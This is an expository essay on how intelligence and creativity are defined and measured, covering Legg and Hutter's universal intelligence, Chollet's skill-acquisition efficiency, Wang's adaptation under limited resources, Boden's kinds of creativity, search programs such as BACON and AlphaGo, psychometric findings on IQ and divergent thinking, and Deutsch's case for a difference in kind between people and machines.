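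Conversely, for any way of acting that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives an agent acting that way almost the maximum score. This machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps acting that way, but gives no more reward after a single departure from it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

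These machines are contrived, and a sensible tester would not choose them. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require that a short program can translate between the machine and some standard computer, but then somebody has to choose the standard computer. Leike and Hutter describe a more ambitious but failed attempt to find natural machines mathematically.

There are other objections to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes a more modest measure, "adaptive reach",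 defined as an agent's average probability of success over a range of environments that the researcher must specify. This gives up the universal scale, but readers can at least see whose choice of environments produced the score.

### Skill for the practice spent

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring performance at all, unless the measurement also takes account of how the system came by it. Programmers who know the task in advance can buy almost any level of skill, either by building in the solution or by supplying unlimited training data. Skill is therefore only what the process of intelligence leaves behind. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

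(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks, which the tester also weights by how much each one matters.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has when it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the simplest rule that worked in training has to change to work in the test. All three are measured from 0 to 1. If a learner is shown that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", the simplest rule is that positive numbers are "true" and negative ones are "false". This rule fails if the test number is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", but a learner that remembered both examples and used the label of the nearer one would succeed. If the simplest rule still works in the test, the task has a difficulty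 of 0 and adds nothing to the score.

Two hypothetical students both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1, and each lesson offers information worth 0.04 of the solution (these numbers are also invented). The fast student needs 10 lessons, so her experience is 0.4. The slow student needs 100, so his is 4.0.

Fast: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8

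Slow: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 4.0) ≈ 0.1

She is about eight times as intelligent on this measure, though they would do equally well on an examination at the end. His experience adds up to more than a whole solution because his teacher had to tell him the same things several times. Her score would not fall if she sat through all 100 lessons, because Chollet does not count information that a learner has already absorbed. A calculator also does badly, but because it starts with the whole solution to its task and has nothing left to generalise.

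Chollet also rejects a single scale for every possible agent. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, a wide range for a body that evolved on the savanna, but could not survive on Venus. Human thinking is also broad but specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when experimenters asked for the longest route, they did worse than a program that always went to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that general intelligence is a spectrum, and that the only sensible reference for machines is the range of tasks that matter to people.

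Nobody can calculate this formula exactly either, because Chollet defines priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs. In practice, he advises comparing systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge, by fixing a level of skill and seeing which one needs the least experience to reach it. He designed ARC, the original version of the ARC-AGI tests, for this purpose. Each puzzle shows about three coloured grids, each paired with a transformed version, and the solver has to work out the rule. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

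The latest version of the test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares how many actions machines and people need. A machine that calculates for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that moves at once, if both make the same number of moves. Aguilera Briones identifies the main danger of this approach, which is that a benchmark of one type of puzzle may measure only a talent for that type of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday concept reduces to it. That doubt seems right, because we also call people intelligent for what they do with skills they acquired long ago.

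### Coping with too little

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang gives three conditions for adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited speed and memory, new tasks can arrive at any moment and become less worth solving as time passes, and those tasks can be of any kind. For the detective, the last condition means that a case may depend on a poison she has never heard of.

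Wang's definition excludes much that other definitions would include. A program that sorts names into alphabetical order has no intelligence, because it has a complete procedure and enough time to carry it out. Animal instinct is excluded for the same reason, however well it works. Wang also excludes the evolution of a species, since he counts only adaptation within the lifetime of one system. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, but it needs infinite computing power, so it has no intelligence in Wang's sense. A language model that learns during a conversation but is exactly the same afterwards would presumably be a borderline case.

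Wang calls adaptation an attempt, not a result. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience has adapted, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Legg and Hutter make a similar point with an example. A man lays out 20 ten-dollar notes, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or no?" You get each note for which you say yes. By the thirteenth note, anyone intelligent says yes every time, but the man intends to shoot whoever says yes to that one. Someone who has not noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but nobody would call that intelligence. Legg and Hutter deal with luck by averaging performance over many environments, so results still matter, whereas for Wang the attempt is enough.

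A published reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger part in the definition, which would bring it closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. This correction is reasonable, because a system that kept adjusting itself without getting better at anything would be a strange example of intelligence.

On this definition, an ordinary program and an intelligent one differ in kind, because running a sorting program faster would not make it adapt. Wang thinks one adaptive system can be more intelligent than another if it takes in knowledge in more forms, reorganises it in more complicated ways, or adapts more efficiently. People and adaptive machines would then differ in degree.

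### Does needing more data make a learner less intelligent?

A language model needs far more examples than a child does. This lowers its intelligence on Chollet's definition, but if only results count, it just means that training took longer.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence can be read as counting only results. They say that adding a limit on resources to the definition is either superfluous or wrong. They argue that a rat that could learn and reason as well as a person would be as intelligent as a person, and that nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or not, and that people do not usually call checking all the possibilities and picking the best intelligent.

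The rat argument, however, concerns computing power rather than data. The formula penalises slow learning. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1/2 for the right action in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that needs one round to discover the right action can collect 1/2 in total, and an agent that needs five rounds can collect only 1/32. But an agent that knew the right action beforehand can collect the whole amount, so the formula doesn't account for how much practice an agent had before the test.

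This is hard to reconcile with what Legg and Hutter write elsewhere in the same paper. They say that solving a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. Yet an agent can earn almost any score with prepared answers. Leike and Hutter show that it could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first actions in a large enough look-up table and acting arbitrarily afterwards. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, writing that they do not care whether an agent with a very high score uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table.

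Chollet counts preparation as well, since whatever a system knew beforehand goes into its priors. Only information relevant to the task counts, so having read every cookery book barely lowers a language model's score on a geometry puzzle. But for a task that resembles its training text, the model's priors may be close to 1, so even a perfect answer shows little intelligence.

Chollet thinks people are born with little knowledge, and that they share most of it with other animals. He argues that natural selection can pass only a little information into our genes, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. This is his reply to the objection, which a defender of language models might raise, that people have had a very long training too, through evolution. If he is right, a person who learns to drive in a few weeks really is gaining more skill from less prior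 knowledge and training.

Two recent proposals avoid reducing intelligence to one quantity. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) separates what an agent can do now from its ability to extend what it can do, and treats efficiency as valuable only when it helps with one or the other. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* treats capability and efficiency as separate axes, so a system can be highly capable but inefficient, or efficient but narrow.

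Distinguishing success at goals from skill at learning seems the best way to settle most of the dispute. The two chess masters in the *Nature* comment play equally well, although one learned ten times as fast. A club that needs a player for tomorrow's match has no reason to prefer either, but a club that will soon need someone to learn Go should choose the faster learner. How much data a learner needed in the past is evidence of how well it will do when examples are scarce, as they often are in new problems. This evidence is not conclusive, because a slow education that took a lot of data may be broad enough to make the next subject easy.

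Needing ten or even a million times as much practice is a difference in degree, and slow learning alone is not evidence of a difference in kind. Chollet's terms can also describe such a difference. A system's potential on a task is the highest skill it could reach after the best possible training, and its scope is the set of tasks on which it could become good enough at all. A machine would differ in kind from people if there were a task that ordinary people could learn and it could not, however long and well its makers trained it.

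### Where the definitions leave room for creativity

For Legg and Hutter, creativity, like consciousness, love and the soul, matters only if it measurably affects performance in some environment, and they expect that creativity does. In their formula, creativity is only a means to reward from the environment, so an agent gains nothing by making something that nobody has yet learned to value.

Chollet's measure has a more definite place for creativity, in generalisation difficulty. A task counts for a lot only if the simplest rule that fits the examples fails on new cases, so the learner has to come up with something the examples did not directly supply. This is creativity in the sense of producing something new to its maker. It need not be new to history, and in ARC it cannot be, because the puzzle's designer already knew the solution. The tester also decides which tasks are valuable. Aguilera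 Briones notes that the definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals.

For Wang, making something new is a routine part of intelligence. A system without enough knowledge has no ready procedure for many of its tasks, so it has to assemble each solution from general-purpose steps, in a sequence that may never occur again. Wang's reasoning program, NARS, also derives some of its tasks from its earlier reasoning instead of getting them from a user, which leaves some room for goals that nobody gave it. Much of what such a system produces may be new but not good, and by Wang's definition the system would still be intelligent for trying.

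## Does intelligence require creativity?

Researchers usually require a creative idea to be both new and valuable. Budd and Scarfe call this the standard definition in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026). They mention a calculator that multiplies 127,763 by 44,554. Perhaps nobody had ever written down the answer, 5,692,352,702, but it isn't creative because it is of no use to anyone.

Value is the vaguer of the two requirements. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) writes that it can mean being interesting, useful, beautiful, simple or richly complex, and that the judgment is partly social. Doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for telling them that washing their hands would prevent childbed fever, and Vincent van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime. Hand-washing saved lives whether or not doctors accepted it, but it is less clear what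 value a painting would have if nobody ever came to like it.

Boden also distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has ever had it before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that the first odd numbers always add up to a square has a P-creative idea, though the ancient Greeks knew it. Boden thinks P-creativity is what psychologists need to explain. That seems right, because whether someone else had the idea first makes no difference to how the thinker came up with it.

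### Three ways to have a new idea

Boden sorts creative ideas by how they arise. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas that people had not connected before, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means working within an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, and finding out what its rules allow. A chemist does this when using the usual rules for joining atoms to design a molecule nobody has made.

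Transformational creativity changes the rules. Under the rule that every organic molecule is an open string of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, which opened up a field of chemistry that had been unthinkable before. People admire such ideas most, but Boden points out that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring within existing rules.

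She also admits that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. Whether a change is deep is a matter of judgment. This makes it harder to separate people from machines by saying that machines only explore.

In 2009 Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest kind for computers, although people find it the easiest. A program can combine stored concepts forever, but picking out the combinations worth having takes the huge stock of associations that an adult has built up. The joke-writing program JAPE had a network of more than 30,000 linked items and produced riddles such as "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." Language models have since acquired a far larger stock of associations from their training text.

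### The mutilated chessboard

A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946 shows what a change of rules or viewpoint can do. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver tries to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. Most people start laying dominoes, end up with gaps they cannot fill, pick up a few and try again.

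Each failure tells them something, but not much. Suppose a solver begins by thinking it equally likely that a covering exists and that none does, so she has 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose she also thinks that, if coverings exist, each attempt has a 1% chance of finding one (the numbers are invented). After 100 failures, the probability that a covering exists is

0.99¹⁰⁰ / (0.99¹⁰⁰ + 1) ≈ 0.27

and her uncertainty has fallen only to 0.84 bits.

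Then she notices the colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 30 dominoes would use up the scarcer colour and leave two squares of the other, which cannot be adjacent. She now knows that no covering exists, and the rest of her uncertainty disappears at once.

She has changed her representation of the problem, the description of it she works with. At first, a state was an arrangement of dominoes on the board, and there were millions of them. Now a state is a pair of numbers, the counts of uncovered squares of each color. She starts at (32, 30), and each domino takes one from both numbers. She needs to reach (0, 0), but the closest she can get is (2, 0). In *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry*, the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson calls such a change restructuring and describes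 it as breaking an impasse by opening new paths for the search.

The solver could see the colours the whole time, so the decisive step brought in no new observation. This is a problem for the view that intelligence is gathering information. The formula for information gain assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from her observations, and such a reasoner would have had no uncertainty about the puzzle. Real solvers have to work out what follows, and how quickly they do so depends on how they describe the problem.

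Computer scientists have made this dependence precise. In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1964) predicted that the puzzle would be very difficult for theorem-proving programs, because the counting argument does not translate readily into the logic they used. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) confirm his prediction in *Apply All, Prove Once*. The standard encoding has one variable for each place where a domino could go. Many programs reason about it by resolution, a rule that combines two statements into a third, and the length of any resolution proof grows exponentially with the size of the board. For a 20-by-20 board, a good modern solver produced a proof of more than 65 million steps.

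The proofs become short if they can use variables that were not in the original problem. Bryant and his co-authors added variables that keep a running tally as the proof moves across the board, counting each horizontal domino as plus or minus one according to the colour of its left-hand square. With this tally, the board can be 140 squares wide before the proof reaches a million steps. However, the tally came from the researchers rather than the program.

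McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, called a solution creative if it involves concepts that are absent from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it. By this definition, counting colours to solve the chessboard puzzle is creative if the puzzle is stated as a list of positions, but hardly so if it is presented on a real board with the colours painted on. This is reasonable, because the answer is easier to see when somebody has already supplied the useful description.

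### Creativity as ordinary search

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first problem-solving programs in the 1950s, thought creative thinking was a kind of problem-solving and needed no special explanation. It differs from other problem-solving in that the result is new and unconventional, the work takes persistence, and the problem is hard even to formulate. In Newell and Simon's later theory, as Scott H. Young (2022) summarises it, solving a problem is a search through an abstract space of possible states, and the solver uses operators to move from one state to another. In the puzzle of covering a chessboard with dominoes, the operators are placing and removing a domino.

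In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell compare the attitude they recommend to that of someone watching a magician pull a rabbit from a hat. A spectator can enjoy the mystery or look for an explanation of the trick.

Simon used the example of a safe to answer the objection that search is too slow to explain much. The safe's lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 100¹⁰ combinations, and a burglar who tries them at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, he needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. Solvers who seem inspired may simply be noticing clues that others miss.

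The mutilated chessboard problem seems to give no signs of progress, since a solver can be one domino short of covering the board and no closer to the answer. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon replied that the solver can also search for a better representation of the problem when the first one keeps failing. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* calls this the "nothing special" view of insight, and reports Kaplan and Simon's finding that more people solve the chessboard problem when its crucial features are easier to notice. On one of their boards, the squares carried the words "bread" and "butter" instead of colours.

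The rival view is that insight breaks with earlier thinking. *Intuition and Insight* describes the representational change theory, in which prior knowledge leads people to impose constraints on themselves without realising it, and they restructure the problem only after reaching a dead end. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reports that chess players solved the chessboard puzzle faster than other people, with less surprise and more certainty, but did no better on a puzzle about eight coins. Knowledge helps if it directs attention to the right features and hinders otherwise, which fits either theory. The theories seem to differ more on what insight feels like than on whether a search for a new description could produce it.

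The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that new ideas, like new species, come from blind variation and selective retention. A thinker produces variations, tests them and keeps those that work. By "blind" Campbell meant that the thinker cannot know beforehand which variation will succeed, not that the variations are random. If she could know, she would already have the knowledge she is looking for. People often guess well, but Campbell attributed their good guesses to knowledge gained from earlier rounds of trial and selection.

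Campbell's theory still needs a criterion for selection, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that a curious mind might select for what he calls compression progress. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a learner stores 1,000 observations at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits. She then finds a rule that takes 500 bits to write down and leaves only 5 bits to store for each observation. The total falls to 5,500 bits, so her progress is the 14,500 bits saved. She makes no progress on random noise or on what she already understands. Schmidhuber uses this to explain interest in science, art and jokes. Unlike the knowledge-seeking agent, his learner can earn a reward by thinking again about old data, as the solver does when she notices the colours.

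Programs can do some of this. From the 1970s, Pat Langley, Simon and their colleagues built a family of programs called BACON, which rediscovered several laws of physics from data. One was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. BACON's rules were roughly these. If two quantities rise together, try dividing one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, try multiplying them. Stop if the result is constant. With distances and times measured relative to the Earth's, the search goes like this:

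| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The program BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law from data on the planets' distances from the sun (D) and orbital periods (P). D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D²/P by D/P and finds that the result, D³/P², is the same for every planet. Nobody had given the program the law, so the result was new to it, although Kepler had found it centuries earlier.

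### How AlphaGo turned search into knowledge

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, is a clear example of Campbell's idea that successful guesses leave knowledge behind for later guesses. One neural network, trained on millions of positions from games between strong human players, proposed likely moves. Another estimated who was winning. During a game, the program followed promising moves many steps ahead and spent most of its time on the lines that kept looking good.

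In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators, some of whom thought it was a mistake. The network trained on human games had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it, so imitating human play alone would not have produced the move. AlphaGo chose it through search, guided by a judgment of positions shaped by playing against itself.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. It began with the rules and random play, and then repeated a loop:

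1. The network looks at a position and gives each move a probability.
2. The program searches ahead from the position, guided by those probabilities, and arrives at better ones.
3. It plays a move according to the improved probabilities, and carries on until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's probabilities, and the winner, without searching.

The improved network then guides the next search. It learns to choose moves that the program previously had to find by searching, so fluid reasoning becomes crystallized skill, which then improves later reasoning. DeepMind's ratings show both effects. On the Elo scale, which chess players also use, the trained network rated 3,055 without searching, nearly matching the 3,144 of the complete 2015 AlphaGo, which did search. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. On the usual formula, its 2,130-point lead over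 the network alone means odds of 10^(2130/400), or about 200,000 to 1, in a single game.

Whether AlphaGo Zero gathered its knowledge or created it seems unimportant. Every fact it learned about Go followed from the rules, but many of those facts were new to people. It gathered a great deal of information from games it had created by playing against itself.

AlphaGo did all of this within fixed rules, however, so it explored in Boden's sense. It also got a clear result at the end of every game, which painters and theorists do not get. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, distinguishes three tiers of creativity, which Budd and Scarfe list as interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Finding a brilliant move in Go might count as extrapolation, but devising a game as good as Go would be invention.

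### Finding the hypothesis and the problem

Critics of the search theory ask where the space of possibilities comes from. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what must follow from a hypothesis, induction tests a hypothesis against cases, and abduction proposes the hypothesis. Suppose the detective finds muddy footprints leading out of a house and none leading in. This would be surprising if the thief had come during the rain, but expected if he had hidden indoors before it started, so she has reason to suspect that he did. Peirce thought abduction was the only kind of reasoning that introduces new ideas. The guessing game doesn't involve abduction, because the player starts with a complete list.

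In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out a weakness in Peirce's pattern. The hypothesis already appears in the premise "if he had hidden indoors before it started", so the reasoner must have thought of it before the reasoning began. Abduction explains when a hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously, but not how anyone comes up with it. Defenders of the search theory can reasonably say that they at least offer a mechanism for this. David Deutsch, by contrast, holds that the ability to create explanations separates people from every existing machine.

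Boden raises a better objection to BACON. She writes that the great step for Galileo and the scientists who followed him was to ask whether mathematics could describe events in nature at all. BACON found mathematical relationships without taking that step, because the program's makers had set it to look for them and to try the simplest first.

The creativity researcher Mark Runco generalises this point. According to Budd and Scarfe, he accepts that AI systems have produced things that are new and effective, but he also requires that the work be authentic, meaning that it expresses the maker's own beliefs and motives, and that the maker intend it. He doubts that solutions are creative if the system neither finds its problems nor cares about solving them, and he calls the output of AI pseudo-creativity. Budd and Scarfe answer with an analogy from the physicist Richard Feynman: an aeroplane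 does not fly the way an albatross does, but nobody calls what it does pseudo-flying. The analogy works well against the demand for a human-like process, but less well against the point about finding problems, because a system either finds its own problems or leaves that to somebody else.

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist, thinks goals can be a hindrance. The steps that lead to an ambitious result often look nothing like it, so someone who accepts only steps that seem to bring the goal closer will miss them. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. Stanley recommends searching for what is new and interesting instead. He regards this search as central to intelligence, whereas Chollet treats it as something beyond fluid intelligence.

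Choosing interesting problems requires some way of telling them from merely odd ones. A team at Google DeepMind led by Tim Rocktäschel defines a system as open-ended if an observer with a fixed model of it finds its products harder and harder to predict, but can predict them better after studying more of its earlier products. Television static is not open-ended because studying it doesn't make it easier to predict, and a clock is not because it never becomes harder to predict. This definition is close to Schmidhuber's idea of compression progress, and it suggests that a machine could choose its own problems by looking for those where it expects to learn most. But people also choose problems for reasons that have little to do with learning, as when a detective wants to solve a murder because someone is dead.

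### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The oldest argument that machines cannot create comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered two objections to machine creativity in the 1950 paper that proposed his test. The first was that a machine never does anything really new. Turing replied that there may be nothing new under the sun, and that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow from what he was taught. The second was that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He said philosophers think otherwise because they assume that a mind that learns a fact sees all its consequences at once.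 Chess shows that this is a mistake, because a player can know every rule without seeing everything that follows from them. A programmer can likewise write every rule of a program without knowing everything that follows.

Surprise alone is weak evidence of creativity, because a dice-rolling machine surprises people too. Boden gives stronger examples. The painter Harold Cohen described himself as a first-class colourist and AARON, the drawing program he wrote, as a world-class one. Boden also remarks that if programmers could tell a computer explicitly what to do, there would be no bugs. Programs can also contain rules for changing their own rules, for instance by random mutation, and keep the versions that do best.

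Some critics Boden discusses accept all this but make a more careful objection, that a program's contact with the world is still fixed in advance. Evolution produced the first light-sensitive organ, which made light part of an animal's environment for the first time. The critics argue that a program could never do this if its makers had not provided for light. Boden answers with an experiment at the University of Sussex, where researchers used simulated evolution to design physical circuits that would produce an oscillating signal. One circuit turned out to be a crude radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. It used features the researchers had not considered, including the order in which they had set the switches and a soldering iron that somebody had left plugged in.

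The result refutes the claim that a machine can never acquire a new sense. Boden concedes that it was an accident and that researchers may be unable to produce such a result on purpose. Eyes also originated by accident, so this does not obviously favour living things.

The remaining part of Lovelace's objection concerns credit. The Sussex researchers decided they wanted an oscillator, and Cohen decided that AARON should draw. Systems that prove new theorems also usually work on problems that mathematicians set. But a student whose supervisor suggests the topic still gets credit for her proof.

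### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists cannot easily test for great ideas, so they mostly test divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. A typical test gives people a few minutes to list unusual uses for a newspaper or a pen. The scorer counts the answers to measure fluency, or has judges rate how original they are. Divergent thinking is a sign of creative potential but is not the same as creativity.

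In 2005 Kim combined the existing studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and divergent thinking. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, here about 3%. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and found an average of 0.25, or about 6%.

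The increase comes from the arithmetic, not from any change in people. Tests measure imperfectly, and the errors make two abilities look less related than they are. The usual correction is

true correlation ≈ measured correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If both tests had a reliability of 0.73, for example, correcting for unreliability would raise a measured correlation of 0.19 to 0.26. Gerwig and colleagues found the same values before and after correction for the studies from the period Kim covered.

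The correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking depends on how the test is run. It was between 0.31 and 0.37 when people worked under test conditions, were told to be creative and were scored on originality. When testers presented the task as a game, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero. Fluid and crystallized intelligence were about equally related to divergent thinking. Perhaps people need knowledge to supply the pieces of an idea, and reasoning to combine them and reject bad combinations.

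Some estimates of the correlation between intelligence and creativity are much higher. *A Minimal Theory of Creative Ability* cites a correlation of about 0.5 and argues that divergent thinking is one of the abilities that make up intelligence. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, list several values between 0.4 and 0.5 and say that low values often come from narrow tests or from mixing very different tests. Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The correlation between intelligence and actual creative achievement is lower. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found 0.16 across 30 studies, with a stronger relationship in science than in the arts.

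Many psychologists have believed that intelligence helps creativity only up to an IQ of about 120. This threshold hypothesis goes back to a misreading of J. P. Guilford, who wrote that a high IQ was almost necessary for high divergent production but not sufficient for it. If he was right, people with low IQs would all score low on creativity and people with high IQs would score anywhere from low to high, so a graph of the scores would form a triangle. The average creativity score would still rise steadily with IQ instead of levelling off at a threshold. Guilford looked for a point where the rise stopped and found none.

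Later studies disagree about whether there is one:

- Kim found correlations of 0.24 below an IQ of 120 and 0.20 above it, a difference that could easily be chance.
- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, tested 568 Chinese children and found a break at an IQ of about 109 for the number of ideas, and at 117 for their originality.
- Weiss and colleagues applied three statistical methods to two samples of about 450 people each. They found no threshold, and recommend that psychologists abandon the idea.
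- Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, studied 9,358 students in an enrichment programme in Hong Kong. They found no break at 120 but a possible one at 102. Below it, ten more IQ points went with one more use for an object, and above it with about 0.3 more.

A real threshold should appear at roughly the same level of intelligence in every study, but this one differs from study to study. Chiang and her co-authors counted only the number of ideas, and their model with a break fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line. *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* reports that higher intelligence helps creative achievement even among very able people. The safest reading is that intelligence helps a little at every level, and perhaps most at the lower end.

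### Part of intelligence, a use of it, or something separate

According to Gerwig and colleagues, psychologists have treated divergent thinking as a facet of intelligence, as a result of it, and as a separate ability that draws on some of the same mental processes. Correlations alone are not enough to show which view is right, because they only reflect differences between people. Eyesight may have little to do with which licensed drivers drive best, since they can all see well enough, but nobody can drive without seeing. In the same way, some creativity could be necessary for intelligence even if the two are only weakly correlated.

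Someone without creativity could never change her representation of a problem, so she would keep laying dominoes indefinitely. She would fail wherever her stored methods failed, which is where fluid intelligence should take over. The ability to produce ideas that are new to oneself and good enough to solve the problem is therefore part of intelligence, at least on any definition that includes coping with the unfamiliar. This ability comes in degrees, since people can need more or fewer hints, and nothing in the evidence from search programs suggests that only a brain could have it.

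Producing ideas that are new to history is better understood as a use of intelligence. It also takes knowledge of what others have done, years of persistence, some luck, and people who can recognise the result, which may be why test scores predict creative careers poorly.

Choosing what to work on is the part of creativity with the best claim to be separate from intelligence. An oracle that could answer every question but never posed its own would not have this kind of creativity. Some would still call it highly intelligent, while Stanley would say that it lacked the smart part. Anyone who argues that machines are unintelligent because they do not create should therefore say whether they mean that machines cannot find new ways of seeing a problem, or only that people still choose their problems for them.

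## Why do some thinkers hold that there is a gap?

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, made the best-known case for a difference in kind in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He draws the line between whatever can create explanations and whatever cannot, rather than between people and machines, and he thinks a computer program could one day be on the same side as people. In an essay whose opening the Oxford Martin School reproduces, he writes that artificial general intelligence must be possible because of a deep property of the laws of physics, by which he means that a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he adds that six decades of research had brought "no progress whatever" towards it.

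### Knowledge as guesswork

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that someone must first guess a theory and then look for its mistakes by argument and experiment. Popper called these two activities conjecture and criticism. He rejected the common view that scientists derive theories from observations, because countless theories fit any set of observations, just as both 10 and 58 can continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8.

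For Deutsch, the guesses that matter are explanations. *The Beginning of Infinity*, Physics Today's review of his book of the same name, describes his standard for a good explanation, which is that its details are hard to change without spoiling it. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the harvest goddess Demeter, whose daughter Persephone had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A different goddess with a different sorrow would have explained winter just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is harder to alter. It also implies that Australia has winter in July, which the myth does not.

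*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) extends the theory from science to the learning of practical skills. In its example, a prehistoric child watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. Copying the exact movements would be useless, because the next piece of wood will have a different shape. The child has to guess what the adult is trying to achieve and what each action contributes, and then correct the guess, since most first guesses are wrong. Deutsch says that Bayesian updating, the method of adjusting probabilities as evidence arrives, cannot do this alone. It can only choose among guesses that somebody has already made, so it cannot find the right one if nobody has thought of it.

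Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent doesn't need to produce hypotheses because it starts with every computable one, but no physical machine could store them all. So Deutsch seems right that any real reasoner needs a way to produce hypotheses as well as a way to weigh them. But he has not shown that ordinary search, which Newell and Simon used to explain creativity, can't produce them.

### The jump to universality

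The next step in the argument is that some systems improve a little at a time until one small change lets them do everything of a certain type. If no letter may appear more than three times in a row, Roman numerals from I to M go up to only 3,999. A new letter for 5,000 would extend them to 8,999, and going further would require another. The system we use now, in which a 7 in the third place from the right means seven hundred, has ten digits and no largest number. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab gives the example of writing. A script with a picture for each word needs a new picture for each new word, but a phonetic alphabet can already spell words that nobody has coined. Computing made a similar jump from calculators, which do only what their makers built them to do, to general-purpose computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory.

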